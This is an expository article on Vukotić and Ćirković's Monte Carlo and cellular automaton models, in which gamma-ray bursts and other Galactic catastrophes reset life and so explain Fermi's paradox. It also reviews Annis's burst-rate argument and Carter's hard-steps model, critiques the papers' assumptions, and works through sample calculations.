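# Vukotić and Ćirković's cellular automaton models of life in the Galaxy

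## The silent Galaxy and the idea of catastrophic resets

Between 2007 and 2012 Branislav Vukotić and Milan Ćirković, of the Astronomical Observatory in Belgrade, published a series of computer models of how life might develop across the Milky Way. In these models, catastrophes strike much of the Galaxy at once and set life on many planets back to an earlier stage. The early models are Monte Carlo simulations, which generate random histories for a large number of planets and count the outcomes, ignoring the planets' locations. The last is a probabilistic cellular automaton (PCA), a grid of cells laid over a map of the Galaxy. Each cell changes state in discrete time steps, with probabilities that depend on its own state and those of its neighbours. Vukotić and Ćirković used the models to argue that astrophysics can explain why nobody has found any trace of aliens.

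### A clash of timescales

Fermi's paradox, the puzzle behind this work, is the conflict between the ample time civilizations have had to spread through the Galaxy and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch where everybody was. James Annis reconstructs the short calculation that gives the question its force in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999). The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, with a star roughly every light-year. A ship moving as fast as Earth moves around the Sun needs 10,000 years to cover one light-year, and a ship at a tenth of the speed of light needs ten. Annis takes 1,000 years for each one-light-year step, which leaves a new colony time to establish itself before it sends out ships of its own. Crossing the Galaxy in 100,000 such steps takes 100 million years, about a hundredth of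 the Galaxy's age of roughly 10 billion years.

Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, estimates that one civilization would need a million to a hundred million years to spread through the Galaxy, a period he calls the Fermi–Hart timescale. The low end is for self-replicating probes, which would copy themselves from local material wherever they arrived. Some estimates fall outside this range, such as the billion years that William Newman and Carl Sagan arrived at in 1981. Ćirković says in *Cosmic Irony*, an essay that preceded the simulations, that such a figure would allow the answer that the aliens are still on their way. But even a billion years is only a tenth of the Galaxy's age.

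Charles Lineweaver's work on planet ages made it hard to explain the paradox by supposing that most Earth-like planets are about as old as Earth, so that civilizations everywhere are only now getting started. Rocky planets need elements heavier than helium, which astronomers call metals and which stars have produced gradually. Where metals are very abundant, however, giant planets tend to migrate close to their star, destroying young Earth-like planets or preventing them from forming. In *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* (2001), Lineweaver therefore multiplied the probability of producing an Earth-like planet by the probability of not destroying it, and combined the result with the history of star formation. He estimated that the average Earth-like planet around a sun-like star is 6.4 billion years old, 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older than Earth, and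 that 74 ± 9 percent of such planets are older than Earth.

The Belgrade papers cite the 1.8 billion years as the median age gap for planets in the Milky Way. Lineweaver computed an average for the whole universe, so the figure is less exact for the Galaxy than its error bar suggests. It also depends on his assumption that the chance of producing an Earth-like planet rises in proportion to the metals available. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016), which presents a later model of the planet population, shows that this assumption affects some results, because Lineweaver's relation concentrates the planets more strongly around stars with the Sun's share of metals. For Fermi's paradox, though, the order of magnitude is enough. A head start of 1.8 billion years is eighteen times the longest Fermi–Hart timescale and 1,800 times the shortest, and Ćirković and Vukotić (2008), in *Astrobiological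 Phase Transition*, conclude that this rules out the easy solution to the paradox.

Lineweaver wrote that old planets imply old life only if life persists once it has started and if supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and similar events matter less than metals do. The catastrophe models start without the second assumption.

They also confine the question to the Galactic Habitable Zone (GHZ), the ring of the Milky Way's disk where astronomers think planets with complex life can exist. Metals are scarce farther out, and supernovae and close encounters between stars are more frequent farther in. Astronomers haven't fixed the zone's edges precisely. Vukotić and Ćirković (2012), in *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata*, place them at 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the Galaxy's centre (roughly 20,000 and 33,000 light-years), with the Sun in between.

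### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson interpreted the silence more generally. *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that expands visibly across space: a suitable star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage and a colonization explosion. Since nothing in the visible universe appears to have completed all nine, at least one step must be far harder than it looks. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all dead matter from becoming such a civilization.

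Hanson is mainly concerned with where the filter lies. If it lies behind us, say in the origin of life or of complex cells, then humanity has already been extremely lucky and may have a long future. If it lies ahead, most species that reach our stage fail soon afterwards, and we should expect to fail too. Discovering aliens would therefore be bad news, because it would suggest that some of the past steps are easy and that more of the filter lies ahead. Hanson suspects that most of it lies in the biological steps, because people understand those least.

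### Annis's proposal

Annis proposed that none of the steps toward intelligence need be especially improbable if astronomical events kept interrupting the sequence until recently. He suggested gamma-ray bursts, which are extremely energetic flashes, lasting seconds, that occur when a massive star collapses or when two neutron stars, the dense remnants of dead stars, merge.

He began with how often bursts occur. Astronomers observed about 300 a year across the sky, which makes 300 million in a million years. Annis divided these among about a billion galaxies in the observable universe and obtained one burst per galaxy every 3 million years or so. That is an average over cosmic history, and he had reason to think that the rate had fallen. Neutron stars form from short-lived massive stars, and star formation was much more vigorous 10 billion years ago than it is today. He therefore let the rate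 in each galaxy decline exponentially:

r(t) = r₀ exp(−t/τ)

Here r₀ is the rate at the beginning and τ is the decay time, the time in which the rate drops to 37 percent of its earlier value. Annis chose τ = 2.5 billion years and called the choice plausible. The average of this function over a history of length T is

r₀ (τ/T) [1 − exp(−T/τ)]

With T = 15 billion years, Annis's figure for the present age of the universe, and an average of one burst per 3 million years, r₀ comes to about 2 bursts per million years. By now the rate has fallen by a factor of exp(6), or about 400, which leaves one burst every 200 million years. (Annis states 220 million; the difference is immaterial.)

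Annis's argument depends on his decision to "explicitly assume that gamma-ray bursts are lethal" to life on land throughout the Galaxy. In partial support, he argues that a burst at the Galaxy's centre would, for a few seconds, deliver gamma rays to Earth with a tenth of the power of sunlight. The atmosphere would stop them, but they might damage the ozone layer, and halving the ozone would multiply the most harmful ultraviolet light at the surface by fifty. Later studies dispute whether this would amount to a mass extinction on a Galactic scale.

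If every burst kills off land life, intelligence has to evolve within a single gap between bursts. Annis therefore needed to know how long land animals take to become intelligent. He plotted brain mass against body mass and found that the brains of birds and mammals are about ten times as heavy as those of fish and reptiles of equal size. Evolution on land took perhaps 200 million years to produce these larger-brained animals, and mammals then took roughly another 100 million to produce humans. Annis rounded both intervals to 100 million years, for a total of 200 million. His unrounded figures add up to 300 million, and both totals are based on Earth's history alone.

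For most of the Galaxy's past, bursts came every few million years and no land animals had time to become intelligent. As the gaps between bursts lengthened toward the 200 million years that intelligence requires, intelligent life became possible throughout the Galaxy at about the same time. Annis likens this to a phase transition, such as water freezing once the temperature drops far enough. Fermi's calculation then overestimates how long civilizations have had to spread. They have had only the time since the last burst, some hundred million years, which is barely enough for one to cross the Galaxy. Annis expects the Galaxy to be full of intelligent life in another hundred million years.

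### How much depends on the decay time

The proposal is attractive because the two figures of 200 million years agree, but this agreement depends heavily on τ. The table changes only the decay time and keeps Annis's average of one burst per 3 million years and his 15 billion years. The last column treats bursts as random events.

| Decay time τ (billion years) | Initial rate r₀ (bursts per million years) | Present mean gap (million years) | Chance that the last 200 million years had no burst |
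|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 720 | 75% |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 200 | 36% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 88 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.05 | 19 | 0.002% |

Ćirković and Vukotić later adopted the value in the bottom row, τ = 5 billion years, for their own simulations, citing cosmological observations. Combined with Annis's average rate, it gives a present gap of only about 19 million years, which would still make intelligence all but impossible, both on Earth and elsewhere. The gap also depends on the assumed age of the universe. With the modern figure of 13.8 billion years and τ = 2.5 billion years, the present gap shrinks to about 135 million years.

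The opposite difficulty also arises, because random bursts arrive at uneven intervals and long gaps can occur even when the mean gap is short. At Annis's value of τ, the formula gives an average of between four and five earlier stretches of at least 200 million years without a burst, of which nearly three would have ended more than a billion years ago. A planet somewhat older than Earth, with animals in its seas ready to move back onto land, could have used any of these stretches, and its civilization would since have had ten times as long as it needed to fill the Galaxy. With τ near 3 billion years, the expected number drops to one or two. Annis's explanation therefore works comfortably only for a narrow range of decay times, and he had no measurement precise enough to show that the Galaxy falls within it.

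### What the proposal needs

The catastrophes have to be lethal across all or nearly all of the Galaxy. One civilization that started early is enough to create Fermi's paradox, so a single sheltered region would restore it.

The rate of resets also has to fall over time to explain both the Galaxy's long silence and our existence. A constant rate high enough to keep the Galaxy silent would have prevented a civilization on Earth as well, while a constant low rate would have allowed civilizations to arise billions of years ago.

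Finally, bursts must be unable to destroy a civilization once it exists. Otherwise, they could undo colonization just as they undo evolution, and the Galaxy might never fill up. Annis thinks this immunity is likely and says little more about it.

Catastrophes other than gamma-ray bursts could also reset life in the Galaxy. Ćirković recounts in *Cosmic Irony* that a 1981 paper had already proposed outbursts from the Galaxy's core, an idea that lost support as astronomers learned more about the Galactic centre. He lists other candidates, including climate change when a planetary system crosses a spiral arm and comet showers set loose by the Galaxy's tides. In the Belgrade papers, any such process is a global regulation mechanism, meaning that it resets life over much of the Galaxy at once and its rate changes over cosmic time. A reset returns life on a planet to an earlier stage, from which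 evolution must start again.

### The Belgrade papers, 2007 to 2012

In *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007), Vukotić and Ćirković turned Annis's argument into a simulation. They combined his declining burst rate with Lineweaver's planet ages and gave each burst a fixed probability of resetting a given planet. They were challenging the physicist Brandon Carter, who had reasoned in 1983 that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and must therefore be very rare.

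Two papers followed in 2008. In *Neocatastrophism and the milky way astrobiological landscape*, Vukotić and Ćirković (2008) examine the limits of models without spatial structure and raise the possibility of using cellular automata instead. *Astrobiological Phase Transition*, by the same two authors, addresses Fermi's paradox directly. The title is their term for a rapid change from a Galaxy with only simple life to one full of complex life, once resets become rare enough. The paper derives predictions from this idea, such as that no one will ever find the remains of a civilization much older than ours. It also explains that a further kind of model was necessary because Carter's argument concerns only how many planets are inhabited at a given time, whereas Fermi's paradox also concerns how far civilizations have spread.

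*Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009), which Ćirković and Vukotić wrote with Ivana Dragićević, sets out the case against Carter at length. Its model, with a million planets of identical age and 200 bursts, is the simplest of the series, though it was published after more elaborate ones. Ćirković and Vukotić reviewed the models so far in *Astrobiological Landscape and Neocatastrophism* (2009) and conceded that the later refinements had produced no new qualitative results because the basic concept had not changed. In *The set of habitable planets and astrobiological regulation mechanisms* (2010), Vukotić kept the Monte Carlo method and concentrated on its inputs, which he argued astronomers could now specify with more confidence.

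The 2012 cellular automaton gave the planets positions. A civilization can settle neighboring cells, so for the first time in the series the simulation could show how much of the Galaxy civilizations occupy as well as how many there are.

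## Simulating resets without space: the Monte Carlo models

The first Belgrade simulations addressed Carter's argument that intelligence must be very rare, a narrower target than Fermi's paradox. If Carter is right, the silence of the Galaxy needs no further explanation. Vukotić and Ćirković wanted to show that his argument fails in a Galaxy where catastrophes strike many planets at once.

### Carter's coincidence

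In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) compared the roughly 4 billion years that evolution on Earth took to produce a scientific civilization with the roughly 10 billion years that the Sun will shine steadily. The pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things, while the Sun's lifetime depends on the weakness of gravity. Carter saw no reason why two unrelated times should agree to within a factor of about two.

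He then asked how long intelligence would take to appear, on average, on planets like Earth if nothing cut evolution short. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared long ago. If it were about the same, two unrelated quantities would match, which Carter thought unlikely in advance. That leaves an average much longer than the Sun's lifetime, in which case most stars die before intelligence appears, and observers live only on the few planets where evolution ran unusually fast. They would typically find, as we do, that a good part of their star's life had already passed, because even faster evolution is rarer still. Carter concluded that civilizations like ours are "likely to be exceedingly rare".

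He also built a small model of what makes evolution slow. It has n critical steps, which later writers call hard steps, each with an average waiting time longer than the star's life. If each step occurs at a rate λ, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is

P(t) = [1 − exp(−λt)]ⁿ

While λt is small, this is close to (λt)ⁿ, which rises more and more steeply when n is large. Planets that succeed therefore tend to do so late, with roughly 1/n of the available time left. Since the Sun has about half its life left, Carter inferred that there were only one or two hard steps, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and the last stage of brain development. Even one is enough for his conclusion, since we would probably be alone in the Galaxy if that step took 10 billion times the Sun's lifetime on average.

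### What shared catastrophes change

Carter ruled out a short average time for intelligence to evolve because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay on Earth. Repeated resets would be such a reason. Intelligence might need only a few hundred million years without a reset, yet appear after 4 billion years because no interval that long came earlier. Observers in such a Galaxy who followed Carter's reasoning would wrongly conclude that they were nearly alone.

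According to Vukotić and Ćirković, Carter assumes that biological evolution is independent of astrophysics and that each planet's history is independent of every other's. A gamma-ray burst that resets much of the Galaxy breaks both assumptions, because it ties evolution to an astrophysical process and restarts many planets within about 10,000 years of each other, the time the radiation takes to cross the Galaxy.

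This reply replaces Carter's coincidence with another, because the catastrophes now have to become rare at about the midpoint of the Sun's life. Correlation between planets does not remove the new coincidence, because Carter compared the time evolution took on Earth with the lifetime of the Sun, and the timing of bursts does not depend on how long the Sun will last.

*Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* draws on two earlier critics of the argument. Wilson objected in 1994 that a single case, not picked at random, is very weak evidence about an average. In 1999, Mario Livio proposed a direct link between stars and evolution. Life on land needs an ozone layer to block ultraviolet light, and a star's mass affects both its lifetime and how quickly oxygen and ozone build up on its planets. If so, a star's lifetime and the time evolution takes could match for a physical reason.

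The 2009 paper also makes a criticism that fits Carter less well. It takes the claim that the probability of intelligence "increases monotonically with time" from a 1986 book by John Barrow and Frank Tipler, calls it central to Carter's argument, and attacks it as a belief in steady progress toward humans. But Carter had written that the apparent evolutionary ladder is largely an illusion, and had cited Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, whose theory that evolution proceeds in fits and starts gave the Belgrade paper its title. Carter's model needs only a period of roughly stable conditions in which rare steps may or may not happen, and the catastrophes challenge that stability.

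### The recipe and its versions

All the Monte Carlo models follow the same procedure:

1. Give each planet a date of birth, in most versions from Lineweaver's age distribution.
2. Draw at random the time that the planet needs for noogenesis, the origin of intelligent observers.
3. Scatter catastrophes through the history of the Galaxy at a rate that falls as exp(−t/τ), with τ = 5 billion years in the 2008 and 2009 papers.
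4. At each catastrophe, reset each existing planet with probability Q.
5. Count the planets that have reached noogenesis at least once.

The last step ignores what happens afterwards. A civilization that destroys itself soon after still counts, so the totals can include extinct civilizations. The versions differ mainly in the first two steps.

| Version | Planets | Planet ages | Noogenesis times | Share of draws below 10 billion years |
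|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1 billion | Lineweaver's distribution | uniform, 10⁸ to 10¹⁶ years | one in a million |
| 2008 | 1 billion | Lineweaver's distribution | log-uniform, 10⁸ to 10¹¹ years | two thirds |
| 2009 | 1 million | all equal | log-uniform, 10⁸ to 10¹⁶ years | one quarter |

A uniform draw makes every year in the range equally likely, while a log-uniform draw makes every factor of ten equally likely. The lower limit of 100 million years comes from Christopher McKay, who suggested that plate tectonics had delayed complex life on Earth by keeping oxygen scarce. He thought complex life might take only that long to appear on a planet without plate tectonics.

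In 2010 Vukotić used the planets from a later model by Lineweaver and colleagues. He distinguished type α catastrophes, which can sterilize part or all of the GHZ, from type β catastrophes, which are local. Both become rarer with time. Under the combined risk, at most about one habitable site in a hundred could develop highly complex life.

Gowanlock and Morrison (2018), in *The Habitability of our Evolving Galaxy*, report that the Kepler space telescope found small planets around stars with a wide range of metal content. This counts against the link between metal content and planet formation in Lineweaver's age distribution. Without that link, more small planets would have formed early, and the models would need still more resets to keep the Galaxy quiet.

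### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration, using the number of catastrophes in the simplest model: 200 over 12 billion years. With τ = 5 billion years, the expected number between times t₁ and t₂, in billions of years, is

N = 200 × [exp(−t₁/5) − exp(−t₂/5)] / [1 − exp(−12/5)]

This gives about 40 catastrophes in the first billion years and 4.4 in the last. If catastrophes arrive at random, a planet that needs a billion undisturbed years has probability exp(−QN) of escaping every reset in that time.

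| Q | Chance in the first billion years | Chance in the last billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 9% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 2 in a billion | 11% |
| 0.99 | less than 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1.3% |

At Q = 0.5, a ninefold fall in the rate of catastrophes multiplies a planet's chance by about 50 million. A gradual decline can therefore produce a sudden change in the Galaxy. At Q = 0.06, the same decline makes little difference, and a planet already has a fair chance at the beginning.

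The percentages are averages over many possible histories, but in any one history, catastrophes strike all the planets on the same dates. At Q = 0.5, each planet has a one in eight chance of escaping every catastrophe in the last billion years if there are three, and less than a one in a hundred chance if there are seven. The planets' chances therefore rise and fall together, which is the correlation the authors were looking for.

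The simplest model works with a slow decline only because it has far fewer bursts. Its 200 catastrophes over 12 billion years amount to one per 60 million years on average, a twentieth of the rate that Annis had estimated for gamma-ray bursts. The present gap between them is about 250 million years, long enough for intelligence to appear. At Annis's rate, the present gap would be about 12.5 million years, compared with 19 million in Annis's longer history of 15 billion years.

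### Plateaus and the age of the Earth

The number of planets with intelligence grows smoothly when Q is small but in steps when Q is close to 1, because each catastrophe then resets almost every planet. A reset planet needs at least 100 million years without another catastrophe to develop intelligence, so the total stays flat while catastrophes come close together and rises when the gap between them is long. In *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* the flat stretches last about a billion years. Vukotić and Ćirković found the effect clearest at Q = 0.99 and noted that one plateau included the age of the Solar System. The program places catastrophes at random, so the timing of any one plateau is also random.

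Because of the steps, planets tend to reach intelligence in batches. Ćirković told Moskowitz, in *Life's Evolution May Depend on Galaxy*, that this has a practical consequence for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence: more civilizations might be contemporary with ours than the ages of their planets alone would suggest.

The 2008 version also recorded how long intelligence took to appear after a planet formed. Ćirković and Vukotić found that the most common value was "tantalizingly close" to Earth's age of about 4.6 billion years, although they had not put that age into the model. As Q increased, fewer planets took longer than Earth. They read this as support for the Copernican assumption, the view that Earth's history is typical.

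Much of this agreement comes from the inputs, however. No planet can take longer than the 10 billion years the simulated Galaxy has existed, and resets lengthen many of the short times, so a peak at several billion years is expected. Ćirković and Vukotić later read the same plot differently. In their 2009 review, they point out that the peaks lie somewhat above Earth's age, so that Earth is among the first planets to produce intelligence and a sudden increase in the number of such planets will follow within about a billion years. A planet can be fairly typical and still somewhat early, but being among the first is a weaker basis for applying Earth's timescales elsewhere.

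### Do the noogenesis times assume the answer?

The versions differ most in the times they allow for intelligence to evolve. The 2007 version drew times averaging 5 × 10¹⁵ years, half a million times the lifetime of the Sun. It therefore took as an input Carter's conclusion that intelligence usually needs far longer to evolve than a star lives. Even without catastrophes, only about a thousand of the billion planets could produce intelligence within 10 billion years. Resets correlated these successes but did not make them more common.

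The 2008 draw stops at 10¹¹ years, which the authors give as the longest lifetime of a sun-like star. Half the planets then need less than 3.2 billion years. This limit excludes from the start Carter's conclusion that the average time is far longer than a star's lifetime. The model therefore assumes that intelligence is common and uses catastrophes to explain why it has arrived late.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is for. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* aims only to show that Carter's argument is unsafe. It says "we do not intend to make a case for the existence of ETIs" (extraterrestrial intelligences) and calls the question of alien life completely open. A counterexample is enough for that aim, and it may assume short evolution times, provided that its inhabitants would see what we see. But the 2008 paper uses the same kind of model to explain the silence of the real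 Galaxy, where the evolution times are unknown, and the simulation can't supply evidence that they are short.

### Hard steps since 2024

Biologists and geologists have meanwhile reopened the question of how improbable the evolution of intelligence was. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative with no hard steps. Earth's surface may at first have been unfit for complex cells and animals. Humans would then have appeared late in Earth's history because suitable conditions developed one after another, but "on time" in the sense that evolution followed fairly quickly each time.

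The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in February 2025. Its lead author, Dan Mills, said that the past transitions "may not have been hard or unlikely in the available time", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*. Like the Belgrade papers, it offers a reason for the delay that Carter found so hard to explain, but it relies on Earth's own chemistry and geology, without requiring a Galactic catastrophe. So far this is an alternative reading of one planet's history, and it does not prove that the steps were easy.

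Carter's model can also accommodate a shorter habitable period. Cowing (2025), in *A Reassessment Of The "hard-steps" Model For The Evolution Of Intelligent Life*, reproduces an estimate that Earth's biosphere has only 1.0 ± 0.5 billion years left, far less than the Sun. On this estimate, the habitable period lasts 5 to 5.5 billion years in all, with about a fifth remaining, and Carter's rule gives about five hard steps instead of one or two. Carter had foreseen this possibility. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) notes that the survey by Mills and colleagues identified five popular candidates for hard steps, beginning with the origin of life, before rejecting the need for any.

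A separate dispute concerns the selection effect. Carter held that we cannot infer from life on Earth how easily life begins, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had begun. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts Whitmire's argument (2023, 2025) that one should ask how probable life on Earth was before anyone knew of it. On that view, our existence is evidence that life starts easily. The same reasoning would count against Carter's claim about intelligence, which relies on selection to reconcile very slow evolution with our existence. Carter's defenders can answer that among enough planets a few will have observers even if intelligence is very rare, and only those observers can ask the question.

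### What value of Q does the evidence allow?

Q combines the chance that a planet lies within reach of a catastrophe with the chance that its life then falls back to an earlier stage. The authors planned to separate the two in later models.

For gamma-ray bursts, Vukotić and Ćirković relied on an estimate by John Scalo and J. Craig Wheeler that a burst can kill eukaryotes, organisms with complex cells, up to 14 kiloparsecs away. They inferred that any burst within 10 kiloparsecs of the Galaxy's centre would reach the whole GHZ. This does not follow if the zone is a ring between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the centre, because only a burst within 4 kiloparsecs of the centre could reach all of it. A burst at 8 kiloparsecs, near the Sun's distance, would reach about 70 percent of the ring.

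Other researchers dispute the range. Arnon Dar calculated in 1997 that the collapse of the massive star Eta Carinae could hit Earth's upper atmosphere with the energy of a one-kiloton bomb per square kilometre. In 2008 Brian Thomas and colleagues obtained much smaller lethal zones and judged the star no threat. If the range were, say, 2 kiloparsecs, a burst at the Sun's distance would reach a sixteenth of the ring. Q would then be at most about 0.06, as in the first row of the table above, where resets barely hold life back.

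Even these percentages are too high, because they assume that a burst radiates equally in all directions, whereas bursts send most of their gamma rays in narrow jets. A jet may harm a distant planet in its path while missing most of the GHZ. Frequent bursts could still reset each planet many times, since a planet's average chance of escape depends only on the product of Q and the number of bursts. But the resets would happen at different times on different planets, so the steps would disappear.

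In the worked example, about 29 catastrophes occur after Earth forms, 27 of them more than 500 million years ago, when nearly all life was in the sea. Gowanlock and Morrison caution that radiation events might not be catastrophic for life in the oceans or underground, and they limit their analysis to complex life on land. Bursts can therefore hardly account for the slow pace of evolution during Earth's first 4 billion years, which is the delay that the reply to Carter has to explain.

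Adrian Melott and colleagues suggested in 2004 that a gamma-ray burst caused the late Ordovician extinction, about 440 million years ago. The Belgrade authors call the hypothesis bold and say that further evidence for it would strengthen their case. Animals survived that extinction and humans eventually evolved, so it counts as a reset only under the authors' broader definition, which includes any disturbance that turns evolution away from a path leading to intelligence. They cite Gould's view that mass extinctions can undo patterns that built up in quieter times. Gould may be right, but nobody can measure how often extinctions delay intelligence and how often they make it possible.

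Ćirković and Vukotić answer doubts about bursts by calling them "placeholders" for any large-scale regulation mechanism. Besides comet showers and spiral-arm crossings, the candidates include neutrinos from collapsing stars and clumps of dark matter passing through planets. The risks add up, so no single mechanism has to provide all the regulation. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* also mentions a civilization that deliberately suppresses others, but sets the idea aside as too speculative.

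Adding mechanisms makes frequent resets more plausible, but it gives less support to the claim that planets are reset at the same time. Planetary systems cross spiral arms at different times, and a cloud of comets around one star threatens only that star's planets. A worldwide glaciation, an example in the 2009 paper of a reset with no outside cause, depends on the history of a single planet. Such events could delay intelligence on Earth and so still answer Carter's argument, but they would not produce the shared timing that appears in the simulations at high Q.

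## Building and running the cellular automaton

The Monte Carlo models could address Carter's argument by counting planets, but a count can't show how far civilizations have spread. A civilization that had settled the whole Galaxy would count as 1, the same as one that had never left its home planet, although only the first would be impossible to overlook. Colonization also changes the count, because a settled planet does not have to evolve intelligence of its own.

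The best-known cellular automaton is John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Conway's rules always produce the same outcome from the same starting pattern, whereas the rules of a probabilistic cellular automaton (PCA) involve chance, so every run produces a different history. Researchers use such models for forest fires, epidemics and city traffic, where large patterns emerge from simple local rules. Vukotić and Ćirković hoped that the Galaxy would behave similarly, so that they could understand its overall development without knowing how life begins on any one planet. They compare their method to the Drake equation, which multiplies a list of factors to estimate the number of detectable civilizations. The automaton also starts from a list of probabilities, but it tracks where and when life develops in the Galaxy.

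### The grid and its rules

The 2012 model covers the Galactic habitable zone (GHZ), the ring between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the Galactic center, with a flat grid of square cells, each 10 parsecs (33 light-years) across. The ring has an area of about 200 square kiloparsecs, so it contains roughly 2 million cells. Time advances in steps of a million years, and all the cells update at the same time. Nothing spreads beyond the edges of the ring.

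Each cell is in one of four states:

- 0: no life
- 1: simple life, such as bacteria
- 2: complex life, such as animals
- 3: a technological civilization

Vukotić and Ćirković treat a cell as a planetary system. But they put neighbouring systems about one parsec apart, so a flat cell 10 parsecs wide would contain about a hundred systems, all sharing one state.

Planets form at the rate Lineweaver estimated. For the catastrophes, Vukotić and Ćirković replaced the smooth exponential decline of the earlier models with a history of star formation reconstructed from observations. According to Vukotić's *Galactic Habitability and Stellar Motion* (2021), the automaton included beamed explosions, representing gamma-ray bursts, and weaker ones that radiated in all directions, such as supernovae. A burst could therefore hit one part of the ring and miss another, which the Monte Carlo models could not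 represent.

The rules form a matrix of probabilities P with three indices, i, j and k. The first two are a cell's present state and its next one. The third gives the cause of the change: k = 0 for causes inside the cell, k = 1 to 4 for the influence of a neighbour in state k − 1, and k = 5 for a catastrophe from outside. P₂₃₀ is thus the chance that complex life produces a civilization unaided, P₂₃₄ the chance that a neighbouring civilization settles a cell with complex life, and P₃₀₅ the chance that an outside catastrophe sterilizes a civilization's cell. The matrix has 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 entries. Most of them are redundant or physically implausible, and the authors list 21 that might matter. They give timescales for six:

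| Change | Cause | Mean time (million years) | Spread (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No life → simple life | internal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Simple → complex life | internal | 3,000 | 100 |
| Complex life → civilization | internal | 600 | 100 |
| Complex life → civilization | colonization | 110 | 10 |
| Simple life → civilization | colonization | 110 | 10 |
| Civilization → simple life | internal | 20 | 10 |

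The first three rows come from Earth's fossil record, in keeping with the Copernican assumption, and add up to 4.6 billion years, the age of the Earth. Vukotić and Ćirković admit that nobody knows how often civilizations or complex life die out, and say they inferred provisional values from two books on global catastrophes. The table has no row for external catastrophes, for which they refer readers to the earlier models.

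Suppose that planets form in a cell 2 billion years into the simulation. If each transition takes its average time, simple life appears at 3 billion years, complex life at 6 billion and a civilization at 6.6 billion. Twenty million years later, the cell falls back to simple life. It needs another 3.6 billion years to regain complex life and a civilization, so it recovers only after the present, which is about 10 billion years into the simulation. A neighbour could colonize the cell in the meantime, but colonization takes 110 million years on average, five and a half times as long as the cell's own civilization lasted.

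### What ten runs produced

Vukotić and Ćirković ran the model ten times and averaged the results. Cells with simple life predominate at late times. They connect this result with the Rare Earth hypothesis, the view that microbes are common in the Galaxy and complex life is rare. Civilizations first appear in significant numbers at about step 7,000, or 3 billion years ago, and increase unevenly from then on.

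Adjacent cells with civilizations form clusters. The authors examined these at step 9,500, half a billion years before the present, and found that the number of clusters with more than S cells falls roughly as

N(>S) ∝ S^(−1.72)

Clusters ten times larger are about 50 times rarer. Most are around 0.1 kiloparsecs long, or ten cells. But by that time, every run had at least one cluster spanning the full 4-kiloparsec width of the ring.

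Vukotić and Ćirković measured how solid the clusters are by drawing a polygon around each one and calculating how much of the polygon's area the cluster filled. Large clusters fill about half of their polygons. The gaps resemble those Osame Kinouchi described in 2001, when he suggested that colonization could leave large regions untouched and that Earth might be in one of them.

The exponent of 1.72 rises slightly over the last billion years, which Vukotić and Ćirković attribute to surviving civilizations adding to the largest clusters. As they write the formula, though, a larger exponent means relatively fewer large clusters. The change is within the error bars in any case.

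The result most directly relevant to Fermi's paradox is V/V₀, the share of the ring that civilizations occupy, which stays far below 1 throughout the last 2 billion years. A cluster can still span the ring's width, because a roughly circular cluster 4 kiloparsecs across covers only about 6 percent of the ring's area, or 3 percent if it is half filled. Vukotić and Ćirković conclude that their model "seems to support the idea" that catastrophes can explain the paradox.

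### Two other versions of the automaton

An earlier trial used a much coarser grid. In *Cellular Automation of Galactic Habitable Zone*, Vukotić and Ćirković (2010) placed the ring between the 21st and 36th cells from the centre, which gives it about 2,700 cells, and used steps of 5 million years. They calculated the chance of each change as

p = A t_i t_res / t_char

where A is a weight between 0 and 1, t_i the time the cell has spent in its present state, t_res the length of a step and t_char the characteristic time of the change. This can't be a probability as printed, because it has units of time. For a cell that has waited 100 million years for a change with a characteristic time of a billion years, it gives 0.5 if one counts in millions of years and 0.0005 if one counts in billions. The formula does work if t_i is a number of steps, in which case the answer is 0.1. Vukotić and Ćirković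 varied the times for colonization and catastrophes, found that the number of civilizations changed smoothly in some cases and irregularly in others, and warned that "no conclusions should be made" from such arbitrary inputs.

A second variant used hexagonal cells instead of square ones. A square cell has eight neighbours if diagonal ones count, and a hexagonal cell has six. Vukotić and Ćirković (2012), in *Hexagonal Lattice PCA of the Milky Way Astrobiological Complexity*, subjected both grids to the same catastrophes and found fewer civilizations on the hexagonal one. They think this is because each cell had fewer neighbours that could colonize it, though they wanted to investigate further. If they are right, the number of civilizations in the model depends partly on the choice of grid, which has no astronomical basis.

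### Which inputs keep the ring empty?

The low V/V₀ in the 2012 model could come from the external catastrophes, the 20-million-year collapse in the last row of the table, or both. Vukotić and Ćirković attribute it to a catastrophic Galaxy without separating the two effects. A calculation from the published timescales shows how much the collapse alone could lower V/V₀.

Without either of them, about three quarters of the cells in the ring would hold civilizations today, even with no colonization. A cell needs 4.6 billion years to produce a civilization, and Lineweaver estimated that 74 percent of Earth-like planets are older than the Earth.

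If only the collapse is added, a cell that has had its first civilization repeats a cycle of 3 billion years of simple life, 600 million years of complex life and 20 million years of civilization. In the long run it spends 83 percent of its time with simple life, 17 percent with complex life and about 0.6 percent with a civilization. Collapse is therefore enough to make simple life predominant and civilizations scarce, even with no gamma-ray bursts.

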